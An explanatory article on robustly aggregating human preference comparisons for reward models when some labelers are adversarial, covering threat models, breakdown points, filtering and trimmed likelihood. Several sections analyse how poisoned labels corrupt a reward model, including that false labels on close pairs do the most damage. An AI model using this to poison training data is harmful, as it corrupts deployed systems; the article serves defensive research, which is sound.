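# Robust aggregation of human feedback when some labelers are adversarial

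## How human comparisons train a model, and what an adversarial labeler is

Robust aggregation of human feedback is the study of how to learn what people prefer from their stated judgments when some of them deliberately answer falsely. The problem comes up in training AI systems such as chatbots. Developers ask people which of two outputs is better, fit a statistical model to the answers, and train the system to produce outputs that score well under that model. Someone who answers falsely can therefore change how the finished system behaves. Researchers have borrowed tools from robust statistics and the theory of fault-tolerant computing to limit the damage, and nearly all of them depend on an assumption about how much of the feedback is false.

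### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with collecting comparisons. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, such as a request to explain a blood test result, and a labeler picks the better one. The two responses and the labeler's stated preference make up one comparison. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of leading models use millions of such comparisons and often treat them as a gold standard.

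The developer then fits a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model, usually a neural network, takes in a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. In the last step, the developer trains the policy, the language model that will eventually answer users. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The method is attractive because nobody needs to judge these new responses by hand, but this also means that any error in the reward model passes into the policy. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, omits the separate reward model and updates the policy directly from the comparisons, so false labels harm the policy there too.

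To turn choices into scores, a developer needs some assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. If the difference is 0, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either response. If A's reward is higher by 1.1, the chance that a labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 1/1.33, or about 75%. Papers on ranking often write the same model with positive weights instead of rewards, so that A wins with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Weights of 3 for A and 1 for B also give 75%.

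The developer fits the reward model by finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If 75 of 100 labelers chose A, the best-fitting difference in reward between A and B is the natural logarithm of 75/25, which is 1.10. If ten of the labelers who preferred A say B instead, the count becomes 65 to 35 and the fitted difference drops to 0.62. With 26 such labelers, the count is 49 to 51 and the reward model ranks B above A. Since a real reward model covers many prompts at once, the false answers also shift the scores of responses that nobody compared.

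Many labelers work through companies that sell annotation, such as Scale AI, Appen and Outlier, which Liu and colleagues name. Users of a finished product also supply feedback when they rate a response or choose between two. Developers also have AI models grade outputs in place of people, following written instructions. An attacker has to get hired to label as a contractor, but may need only an account to give feedback as a user. The person who writes an AI grader's instructions can change every label it produces. No single labeler can do that, so this person belongs with the overseers who control the labeling process.

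### Kinds of bad label

A label can fail to match the better response for several reasons, and only some of them involve lying.

Random error is the least harmful source of wrong labels. If A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a quarter of sincere labelers will still choose B. The model already accounts for these errors, and they average out as labels accumulate.

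Carelessness is different because the labeler hasn't really judged the pair. Liu and colleagues attribute it to exhaustion, lack of expertise and the wish to save effort. In their model, the labeler either attends to the pair and answers according to the true preference probability, or flips a coin. If half of the answers in the example are coin flips, A's expected share falls from 75% to 62.5% and the fitted difference from 1.10 to 0.51. A stays ahead because coin flips pull its expected share toward one half but not past it. Treating carelessness as a coin flip is an optimistic assumption, because a tired labeler might instead always pick the longer response, which would bias the reward.

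Honest labelers disagree because the question often has no single right answer. One labeler wants a short explanation of the blood test and another wants a thorough one. Liu and colleagues point out that preference data differ in this way from image classification, where a picture either shows a cat or doesn't. They also cite reports of preference noise above 20% in many datasets, but where no true label exists, we can't cleanly separate mistakes from differences of taste in such a figure.

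Strategic misreporting is when a labeler misstates a real preference to pull the combined result toward it. For example, someone who mildly prefers short answers might mark every long one as worse because they expect other labelers to favor long ones. Liu and colleagues describe work by Hao and Duan (2024) that models labelers who misreport their preference probabilities for this reason. Such labelers don't wish to lie for its own sake, and some aggregation rules (procedures that turn many labelers' comparisons into one reward or ranking) are designed to remove their incentive to do so.

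A malicious labeler wants to do harm, or wants a particular outcome regardless of the honest answer. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes both aims in tasks where paid crowds sort data into classes. An attacker may try to lower the accuracy of the whole system or to get specific items misclassified. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) adds a commercial motive, since some voters in a ranking may compete directly with the entity that runs it. Malicious labelers do more damage per label than careless ones. In the running example, coin-flippers would erase A's lead only if they made up the whole crowd, but the expected vote is a tie if just a third of the labelers always answer B.

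A single vote for B is compatible with every one of these explanations, so much of the theory assumes the worst case instead of modeling motives. An adversarial labeler, also called a Byzantine labeler, may answer in any way, knowing the method and the other labelers' answers. A guarantee that holds against such a labeler also holds against a careless or strategic one, provided that the number of labelers who depart from the assumed honest behavior stays within the assumed limit. If the method assumes one shared reward, a sincere labeler with unusual taste counts toward that limit, so the guarantee covers fewer actual liars.

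### Two ancestries

The formal definitions come from two older fields, robust statistics and Byzantine fault tolerance. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber asked how to estimate the center of a set of measurements when a small fraction of them come from an unknown source, and much of robust statistics grew from that question. He proposed a compromise between the median and the mean, which a single extreme value can shift by any amount. Byzantine fault tolerance is a branch of computer science named after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". Its best-known result is that, with oral messages, the generals can succeed only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Research on feedback adopted the assumption that traitors may behave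 arbitrarily, but the two-thirds threshold does not apply to labeling. It arises because a traitor can tell different generals different things, whereas a developer gathers all the labels in one place.

Lamport and colleagues also remark that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is a bad one. This is less reassuring for a reward model than for a single vote, because the model generalizes the outcome of each vote to prompts that nobody has judged.

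### What the adversary may change

A threat model defines what an adversary knows, what they can alter, and how much of it. Work on human feedback mostly uses three threat models, which differ in whether that amount is measured in comparisons, labelers, or flipped labels.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define the attacker by the share of comparisons he can corrupt, regardless of who gave which answer. He inspects a finished dataset of N comparisons and then alters up to εN of them however he likes, by flipping the label, changing the recorded outputs, or both. If ε is 5%, he can alter 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons.

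The attacker the paper describes is stronger than Huber's, although the paper calls this Huber contamination. In Huber's original mixture, each data point comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a noise distribution of the adversary's choosing with probability ε. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) contrasts this with strong contamination, in which the adversary sees the sample, then replaces up to an ε fraction of it with arbitrary points. Huber's adversary cannot see the sample and can only add points. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes, the number of bad points in a sample of size N equals εN only on average in Huber's mixture, while the strong model caps it at εN.

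If only 40 comparisons in a dataset concern the safe dose of some drug, Huber's adversary could add enough noise on that topic to outnumber the 40 honest answers, but he couldn't erase them. An attacker of the kind Mandal and colleagues describe, allowed 5,000 alterations, can find and overwrite all 40 and have 4,960 left.

How much an attacker gains from seeing the data first depends on the task. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, compared an adversary who sees the honest sample with one who must commit beforehand. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution requires the same order of samples against either adversary. The narrower task of testing whether the mean is zero can require a larger sample against the adversary who sees the data. This matters in practice because keeping training data secret is a partial defense only if it weakens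 an attacker. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) argues that the two kinds of adversary are equally powerful if the sample can grow by a polynomial factor, and the gap in mean testing is within that allowance. Fitting a reward model looks more like estimation than testing, so secrecy probably helps the developer little. The equivalence compares adversaries with the same powers to add or remove data, so it doesn't give Huber's adversary the power to delete those 40 answers.

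Datar and colleagues measure corruption by the share of labelers who are adversarial. Out of K voters, F are Byzantine and the rest answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. A single adversary may control all F, and he knows the honest votes, the true weights, the algorithm and which pairs are up for comparison. Earlier work they discuss assumed only that bad voters invert the honest probabilities, which is much easier to handle because an inverted vote is still informative once someone detects it. Traganitis and Giannakis assume adversaries of intermediate strength, who may cooperate and answer arbitrarily but see only the items, not the honest answers. This seems closer to the position of contractors working from separate accounts.

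Two assumptions limit where Datar and colleagues' setting applies. The first is that all honest voters share the same weights, which rules out honest disagreement. The second is that the developer assigns pairs to voters before any votes come in, so an adversary can't choose which pairs to judge. This second assumption fits a contracted workforce better than product users, who write their own prompts.

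**A budget of flipped labels.** The third definition is used in online learning, where the algorithm picks a new pair to compare in each of T rounds and updates as it goes. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) let the adversary see both the chosen pair and the true preference before deciding whether to flip the label. The adversary can flip at most C labels in total and can't change the outputs. In the closest earlier model, as Di and colleagues describe it, the adversary had to act before knowing which pair the algorithm would pick. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) keeps the budget and adds a separate limit on how long an adversary may hold labels back.

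C is a count, so if it stays fixed, the corrupted share of the comparisons shrinks as the dataset grows. A thousand flips in 100,000 rounds corrupt 1% of the comparisons, but only 0.5% if the developer doubles the number of rounds. If the share is fixed instead, doubling the comparisons also doubles the number of false ones. A fixed budget suits a one-time intrusion, while a fixed share better describes an adversarial labeler who keeps answering for as long as there is work.

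The same attack can look mild or severe depending on which quantity the developer bounds. Labeling platforms rarely divide work evenly. If 1,000 labelers produce 100,000 comparisons, and 50 adversarial labelers answer 400 questions each, then 5% of labelers are corrupted but they supply 20% of the comparisons. If they reverse every honest answer, C is 20,000. A guarantee that covers 5% of comparisons does not apply here, although a developer who counted only labelers might think it did. However, all the false answers are in 50 people's records, so a method that tracks labelers can look for them there. The attacker in Mandal and colleagues' model could instead spread the same 20,000 alterations across everyone's work. If the developer limits each labeler to 100 comparisons, both shares are 5%.

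## How much corruption any aggregation rule can withstand

If seven honest labelers rate a response 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and three corrupted labelers each rate it 100, the false scores raise the mean from 6.7 to 34.7. The median, the middle value once the scores are in order, moves only from 7 to 7.5. If the three labelers had written a million instead of 100, the mean would be about 300,000, but the median would still be 7.5 because it depends on how many scores lie above it, not how far above.

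### The breakdown point

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of scores that an attacker must alter to move an estimate past any limit. Altering one score out of n can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/n, while the median's is about one half. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to a 1968 dissertation by Frank Hampel.

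The corrupted labelers in the example add scores instead of altering honest ones. For that case, *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) gives a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1) for the mean and 1/2 for the median. This matches the example, where six added scores of a million leave the median at 8 but a seventh raises it to about 500,000. Below the breakdown point, an estimate can still be wrong, as the shift from 7 to 7.5 shows, but the attacker can't make the error arbitrarily large.

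A rule that always answers 7 has a breakdown point of 1, so the measure is only useful for rules that respond to the data. The usual requirement is that adding a constant to every score changes the estimate by the same constant. Davies and Gather prove that no rule with this property has a breakdown point above one half. Suppose the honest scores are 6, 7 and 8 and the corrupted ones are 1,006, 1,007 and 1,008. Subtracting 1,000 from all six gives 6, 7 and 8 again, together with three corrupted scores around −993. The rule's estimates for the two sets must differ by exactly 1,000, so they can't both be near 7. An attacker can use any number in place of 1,000, so the error has no limit.

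Real rating forms have a maximum score. If the maximum is 10, the three corrupted labelers can raise the mean only to 7.7, and the median is only slightly better, at 7.5. Corrupted labelers cannot move any estimate arbitrarily far on such a scale, so the definition needs adapting. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes the same need for any bounded quantity.

Comparisons are the extreme case because each answer has only two possible values. The Bradley–Terry model has the same mathematical form as logistic regression, and Davies and Gather construct a version of logistic regression whose estimates stay finite even if an attacker replaces nearly all the data. But finite estimates can still rank every pair the wrong way round, so the breakdown point that matters for comparisons is the smallest corrupted share that can reverse the result.

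### Votes between two outputs

Suppose a share p of honest labelers prefers A to B, and a corrupted share ε of the labelers who judge this pair always votes B. A then receives p(1 − ε) of all the votes. B wins the majority once that falls below one half, which happens when

ε > 1 − 1/(2p)

Suppose a share p of the honest labelers prefers A to B, and every corrupted labeler votes for B. The majority flips once 29% of all labelers are corrupted if p is 0.7, 9% if p is 0.55, and 2% if p is 0.51. The threshold reaches 50% only when the honest labelers are unanimous. An attacker who can overwrite honest votes needs even fewer, because each change takes a vote from A and gives one to B. The share of votes to change is then p − 1/2, which is 20% for p = 0.7 and 5% for p = 0.55.

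The median doesn't help here. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the median is the majority choice. A false vote for B is not an outlier, since many honest labelers cast the same vote. No other way of counting does better. With p = 0.7 and ε at the threshold of 2/7, the vote is a tie. It would also be a tie if 70% of honest labelers preferred B and the corrupted ones all voted A, so a developer who sees only the count can't tell which has happened.

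More generally, the developer sees the share q of all votes that went to A and wants to know p. If a fraction a of the corrupted labelers voted for A, then

q = (1 − ε)p + εa

The developer doesn't know a, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Solving for p at these two extremes gives the range of honest preferences consistent with the count:

(q − ε)/(1 − ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1 − ε)

The lower end applies if every corrupted labeler voted for A, and the upper end if they all voted for B. Since p is a share, the range also stops at 0 and 1. Take ε = 0.1. If A receives 63% of the votes, p lies between 0.59 and 0.70, so most honest labelers prefer A however the corrupted ones voted. If A receives 52%, p lies between 0.47 and 0.58, so the majority of honest labelers could prefer either response. We can be sure that most honest labelers prefer A only if q exceeds (1 + ε)/2, which is 55% here.

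Economists derived bounds of this kind for faulty survey data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes Horowitz and Manski's 1995 result that a mean can still be confined to a range when data are contaminated, as long as the probability of contamination is below one. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) restates the result for when the analyst knows only an upper limit on that probability. The range above also holds in that case, because a smaller corrupted share gives a narrower range inside it.

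Horowitz and Manski distinguish contaminated data, where errors occur independently of the true answers, from corrupted data, where errors may depend on them. An attacker who reads the honest votes and chooses which to overwrite produces corrupted data. If he alters a fraction ε of the votes and the observed share is q, the original share can be anywhere from q − ε to q + ε. With 10% of votes altered, an observed 63% is consistent with an original share of 53% to 73%, and an observed 52% with 42% to 62%.

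Collecting more labels doesn't narrow these ranges. In the 52% vote, suppose corrupted labelers add votes and make up 10% of the total. If they all voted B, about 58% of honest labelers prefer A, and if they all voted A, about 47% do. Either case produces a 52% vote, however many votes the developer collects. Going from a thousand votes to a million reduces the sampling error in q from about three percentage points to a tenth of a point, but if a tenth of the new votes are corrupted too, the range for p remains 11 points wide.

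The error floor is the error that remains under corruption no matter how many labels the developer collects. With vote counts alone, the developer can lower it only by reducing ε. If the developer knew that at most 2% of labelers were corrupted, the same 52% vote would put p between 0.51 and 0.53, and A would win. Collecting more votes does help against an attacker who can cast only a fixed number of false votes.

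The floor also makes the size of the reward difference uncertain, even where the ranking is secure. In the 63% vote, the Bradley–Terry difference between A and B could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.85. The range is wider for near-unanimous votes. If A receives at least 90% of the vote and ε is 0.1, all the honest labelers might have preferred A, and the Bradley–Terry model then puts no upper limit on the difference. This uncertainty matters because training responds to the size of the difference as well as the ranking.

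### Why one half is the limit

A single vote reveals little about a labeler, but hundreds of answers from the same person form a record, and honest labelers' records should look alike if they all share one reward. Datar and colleagues use these records in an algorithm that tolerates any corrupted share of labelers below one half, well above the 9% that can flip a close vote. Every method fails at one half, which can be proved by comparing just two hypothetical scenarios.

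Suppose there are 100 labelers, a reward r that ranks A above B, and a reward r′ that ranks B above A. In one world, r is the true reward. Labelers 1 to 50 are honest and answer according to r, while labelers 51 to 100 are corrupted and answer every question according to r′. In the other world, r′ is the true reward. Labelers 51 to 100 are honest and answer according to r′, while labelers 1 to 50 are corrupted and answer every question according to r.

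Each labeler behaves identically in both worlds, so the developer's data has the same distribution in both, even if it includes a record of who gave each answer. Any aggregation rule must therefore put A above B with the same probability, s, in both worlds. The rule is right with probability s in the world where r is true and 1 − s in the world where r′ is true. These can't both exceed one half, so no rule is guaranteed to beat a coin flip. The argument holds for any number of answers and any amount of computing power. It also covers larger corrupted shares, since the surplus corrupted labelers can give the same answer to everything.

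Datar and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about rankings. If at least half of the voters are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee, for every set of true weights, a probability above one half of returning weights whose relative error shrinks to zero as the number of objects n grows. In their proof, half of the objects have b times the weight of the other half in one world, and the two halves swap weights in the second world. If an algorithm succeeded more than half the time in both worlds, some single output would have to be close to both sets of weights. That is impossible for large n, because any output has a relative error of at least about (b − 1)/(2b) in one of the worlds, which is a third when b is 3.

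The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't imply that a corrupted majority will always defeat every method. Real liars may be clumsy, fail to coordinate, or disagree with one another so much that the honest labelers form the largest consistent group. But a developer who relies on this is assuming something about how the liars behave, which the worst-case approach is meant to avoid.

The proof no longer works with 49 corrupted labelers out of 100. Swapping the honest and corrupted roles would make 51 labelers corrupted, which the assumption of an honest majority rules out. The data don't rule out that possibility, so the developer has to justify the assumption with other evidence, such as how the labelers were recruited.

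The same problem appears in methods that learn how far to trust each labeler. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give labeler k a trust value α_k and extend the Bradley–Terry model to

P(labeler k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k (r(A) − r(B))))

A positive trust value α_k means that the labeler tends to answer according to the reward, zero means that the answers are coin flips, and a negative value means that the labeler tends to reverse them. A method can therefore learn from a consistent liar by reading each answer backwards. However, the probability of an answer depends only on α_k multiplied by the difference in reward, so reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves it unchanged. For example, a trust of 1 with a difference of 1.1 gives a 75% chance of preferring A, and so does a trust of −1 with a difference of −1.1. Both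 versions therefore have the same likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to the observed answers) on any dataset.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is essentially the only serious ambiguity if the comparisons link all the outputs and the labelers overlap in the pairs they judge. Once the developer also fixes the scale of the trust values, the data determine the reward up to an added constant and a sign. The constant is harmless, since only differences in reward affect choices. But the sign remains unknown because the data can divide the labelers into two opposed camps without showing which camp is honest. A policy trained on the reversed reward would learn to produce the responses that honest people like least.

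The developer has to determine the sign of the reward using an assumption or data from outside the comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable labelers outnumber adversarial ones, and in their simulations the learned reward is reversed when that assumption fails. The alternative is to use a small sample of verified judgments, as Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) propose in *Learning from Untrusted Data*.

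### Why Byzantine agreement needs more honest parties

The one-half limit is more lenient than the two-thirds threshold in the Byzantine generals problem. Both come from situations that an honest party can't tell apart, but the generals have no trusted person to collect their messages.

The smallest example has a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three being a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must act alike, and they must obey the commander if he is loyal. Lecture notes from Imperial College London compare two cases:

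- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat.

In both cases, Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But when the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 hears "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1, so by the same reasoning he has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, and the plan fails.

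Under the two-thirds threshold, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members in total, so ten traitors require a group of at least 31. Lamport and colleagues prove this for oral messages, where a traitor can misreport what someone else told him.

A developer who collects labels centrally doesn't face conflicting messages of this kind and needs only 2f + 1 labelers for an honest majority when f are corrupted, or 21 when ten are. That is only the minimum, and the honest labelers must also share a reward function and answer enough questions for their agreement to show.

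The lower number depends on trusting whoever runs the aggregation. If several companies pooled their labels and had to agree on one reward model by exchanging messages of this kind, with no trusted center, the 3f + 1 requirement would apply to the companies, because a dishonest one could report different labels to each of the others.

### The error floor in many dimensions

A reward model has many parameters, so an attacker can push it in many directions. Each comparison pulls the parameters in some direction, and ordinary fitting follows the average pull. The underlying statistical problem is to estimate the mean of d-dimensional vectors when a fraction ε of them is corrupted. Suppose for now that the honest vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction.

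Some error is unavoidable even in one dimension. If two Gaussians have means about ε apart, an adversary can mix an ε fraction of noise into each so that the two mixtures are identical. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that no method can guarantee an error below the order of ε, even against Huber's weaker adversary and with unlimited data. In one dimension, the median achieves an error of this order.

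The obvious way to extend the median to vectors is to take the median of each coordinate separately. If 5% of the vectors are corrupted and have enormous values in every coordinate, they shift each median by about 0.066 standard deviations. The total error across d coordinates is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, or 0.066 × √d, so with 10,000 coordinates the estimate is 6.6 standard deviations from the truth. For a corrupted fraction ε, the error grows as ε√d, without limit as the dimension rises.

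Discarding vectors that lie far from the center doesn't solve this. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical honest vector is about √10,000 = 100 from the mean, because it deviates a little in every coordinate. An attacker can place the 5% of vectors he controls at the same distance, all in one direction. Their distance looks normal, but they move the mean by 5.

The Tukey median was already a better estimator in theory. It considers every direction, not only the d coordinate axes, and has an error of order ε whatever the dimension. But computing it is intractable in general. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave some of the first practical algorithms whose error doesn't grow with d. The best known of these is filtering.

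Filtering relies on a side effect of the attack. If an ε share of vectors moves the mean by δ in some direction, those vectors must lie about δ/ε from the true mean in that direction, on average. They therefore add at least about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. In the example, δ is 5 and ε is 0.05, so the false vectors add 500 to a variance that should be 1. The algorithm works as follows:

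1. Compute the covariance matrix of the data and find the direction in which the variance is largest.
2. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, return the ordinary mean.
3. Otherwise, remove vectors that lie unusually far out in that direction, then start again.

The removal step inevitably discards some honest vectors. In the basic version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, the cutoff ensures that more than two-thirds of the vectors removed at each step are corrupted. The algorithm doesn't need to find every corrupted vector, because if the remaining corrupted vectors point in random directions, their effects largely cancel and do little harm.

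How low the floor goes depends on what the developer can assume about honest data. Ignoring constant factors, the main results are:

| Method | Assumption about the honest vectors | Error | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each coordinate | Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√d | Yes |
| Tukey median | Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε | No |
| Filtering | Variance 1 in every direction, extreme values about as rare as in a Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | Yes |
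| Filtering | Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | Yes |

Both rates for filtering are the best possible under their assumptions, up to constant factors. At ε = 5%, they are roughly 0.09 and 0.22 standard deviations, ignoring those constants. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) proves the √ε rate for a filter that requires only a limit on the variance.

The weaker assumption leads to a higher floor because it allows honest data to contain a small, distant cluster. Suppose 5% of honest vectors lie about 4.5 standard deviations out in one direction. They add 0.05 × 4.5² ≈ 1 to the variance, so a limit only slightly above 1 allows them, and they move the mean by 0.22. An attacker could delete this cluster or fabricate one like it, and the developer couldn't tell. In preference data, the cluster might be a minority of sincere labelers with strong views, so the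 stronger assumption may not hold. Robust estimation of the mean is impossible without some assumption about the honest data.

The other limitation is sample size. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) reaches both floors in time nearly proportional to the size of the data, but the number of vectors must still grow with the dimension d, roughly as d/ε² for the lower floor and d/ε for the higher one. With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 5%, that is about 4 million vectors or 200,000, again ignoring constants. A neural reward model with a billion parameters would need 20 billion comparisons even for the higher floor, while developers collect millions. The guarantees are therefore most relevant to rewards that depend on a modest number of features.

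Diakonikolas and colleagues also treat yes/no data directly. When every labeler judges the same d pairs, each labeler's answers form a vector of zeros and ones. If honest labelers share the same preference probabilities, answer each pair independently of the others, and aren't close to unanimous on any pair, filtering recovers the whole vector of honest vote shares with a total error of order ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of pairs.

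Liars who can't be detected on one pair can become detectable over many. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, 55% of honest labelers prefer one response, and 5% of all labelers always vote against it. On any one pair, a false vote looks the same as a vote from the honest 45%. Across all 100 pairs, however, the false votes are correlated, which raises the variance in their shared direction from about 0.25 to 1.7. Filtering would detect this increase, but it would also detect a group of honest labelers who consistently prefer short answers, since their votes are correlated too, and might remove them as though they were liars.

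The guarantee limits the total error over all the pairs, not the error on each one. A corrupted labeler can answer honestly on 99 pairs and lie only on the hundredth, where his vote looks like any other. For that pair, the developer knows only that p lies in the range the vote count allows.

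## Estimating the reward when some comparisons are corrupted

Ordinary training already tolerates some false labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how many by training reward models on 160,800 human comparisons published by Anthropic, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random share of them that ranged from 0% to 50%. The reward models started from either DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, or Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion.

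Wu tested every reward model on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these in which the model scores the preferred response higher, and the reward margin is how much higher it scores that response on average. The margin fell to half its original size at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. This decline was hard to detect from accuracy, which for DeBERTa dropped by 0.9 percentage points at a 10% swap rate and 4.5 points at 30%, and reached chance only at 50%. The swaps were in addition to any errors already in the dataset, which Wu estimates at 10–15%.

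Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which response scores higher. Random swaps, like those from careless labelers flipping coins, shrink the difference in reward between two responses but don't reverse it if fewer than 50% of labels are swapped. Large differences shrink the most. Swapping a fifth of the labels cuts a difference of 1.10 to 0.62 and a difference of 4.6, where 99% of labelers prefer the same response, to 1.35. A reward model trained on these labels is therefore worse at distinguishing a big improvement from a small one.

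To test whether this affects the finished system, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response each reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%. Every corrupted model's own top scores still rose with more candidates, but that is no evidence that the reward is right, because under any scoring rule the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, where a policy can also learn to exploit errors in the reward.

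A standard statistical test that compared the reward model with one trained on clean labels detected the corruption in 64% of trials at a 10% swap rate and in all trials at 20%. This test has little practical use, because a developer who had the clean labels would train on them instead.

Errors do more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. At a 30% swap rate, Wu compared swapping the closest pairs, whose two responses had the most similar scores, with swapping the clearest ones. Swapping the closest pairs nearly eliminated the margin for both DeBERTa and Gemma, while swapping the clearest pairs largely preserved it. In the DeBERTa models, errors on close pairs changed the preferred response in 40% of test comparisons, against 23% for errors on clear pairs. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. False votes are also hardest to distinguish from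 honest ones on these pairs.

### Trimming the comparisons that fit worst

If most comparisons are honest, a reward close to the truth should make most of the recorded answers probable and many of the false ones improbable. Mandal and colleagues build on this with trimmed likelihood, which fits the reward only to the comparisons that it explains best. Nobody can check every possible subset of a large dataset, so the algorithm alternates between choosing comparisons and fitting:

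1. Use the current reward to compute the probability of each recorded answer.
2. Keep the 1 − ε share of comparisons with the most probable answers.
3. Refit the reward to those comparisons and return to step 1.
4. Stop once the likelihood barely improves.

With 100,000 comparisons and ε = 5%, the algorithm sets aside 5,000 each round. If the current reward gives A a 95% chance of winning, an answer of B has a probability of only 5% and is likely to be removed. It can return later, because each round considers all 100,000 comparisons again. Choosing which comparisons to keep and refitting the reward never lower the likelihood of the retained comparisons, so the process settles, though not necessarily on the best possible subset. Mandal and colleagues prove that the result is still good enough when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons vary enough in all of them.

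Trimming can also remove honest answers. Suppose nobody lies, 100 labelers split 75 to 25 in favor of A, and the developer sets ε to 10%. The least probable answers are votes for B, so the algorithm removes ten of them. The count becomes 75 to 15, and the fitted difference rises from 1.10 to 1.61. If liars have given B the majority, trimming removes honest votes for A. On a single pair, trimming only strengthens whichever side is ahead. It helps when many pairs share features, because honest answers about other pairs can make a false answer improbable under the fitted reward.

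Sharing features also creates a vulnerability if an attacker can alter the recorded outputs as well as the labels. A comparison with extreme features can shift the fitted reward so much that its false label looks probable. Mandal and colleagues therefore rescale the features so that honest comparisons vary about equally in every direction, and apply the filtering algorithm to remove outliers before trimming.

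### Coverage and pessimistic planning

A reward estimate that is accurate on the collected comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy may behave in ways that few comparisons address. Any guarantee about the policy therefore depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the trained policy's behavior. Suppose responses have two features, length and accuracy, and every comparison is between two equally accurate responses. These comparisons show how labelers value length, but not how they value accuracy.

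Mandal and colleagues plan pessimistically when coverage is incomplete. Their algorithm collects all the rewards that fit the data almost as well as the trimmed estimate, then looks for the policy with the best worst case among them. It measures each policy against a fixed reference policy, because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. For example, suppose one policy has an estimated advantage of 5 over the reference, with a plausible range of 1 to 9, and another has an estimated advantage of 4, with a range of 3 to 5. The algorithm chooses the second, because its worst case is 3 rather than 1. This makes it harder for an attacker to promote a rarely compared behavior with a few false labels. Part of the allowance for uncertainty is proportional to ε and doesn't shrink with more data, so the error floor remains.

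The policy's error is the expected reward it loses relative to the best policy. Mandal and colleagues prove three rates for it:

| What the comparisons must cover | Error grows as | At ε = 1%, before constants |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | about ε | 0.01 |
| Every direction in which the best policy's behavior varies, with especially good coverage of its average features | √ε | 0.1 |
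| Every direction in which the best policy's behavior varies | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

The error of 0.01 is too low. The exact rate for full coverage includes a factor of e^√ln(1/ε), which is about 8.5 at ε = 1%, so the error is closer to 0.09, hardly better than the 0.1 in the next row. Full coverage has a clear advantage only at much lower corruption. At ε = 0.01%, its error is 0.002, compared with 0.01 for the √ε rate.

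The gap between √ε and ε^(1/4) comes partly from how the algorithm searches for the worst case. For each candidate reward, it calls an existing robust reinforcement learning method, which returns the best achievable value with an error of order √ε. That method doesn't return how the value would change if the reward changed slightly, so the algorithm estimates this from small differences between values. Taking these differences amplifies the errors in the values, and the final error is of order √(√ε) = ε^(1/4). Mandal and colleagues then construct a reinforcement learning method that directly returns how the value changes with the reward, which restores √ε under the additional coverage condition. This also reduces the number of calls. With ten features, one decision per task and ε = 1%, the search needs around a hundred calls instead of on the order of 10¹¹, ignoring constants.

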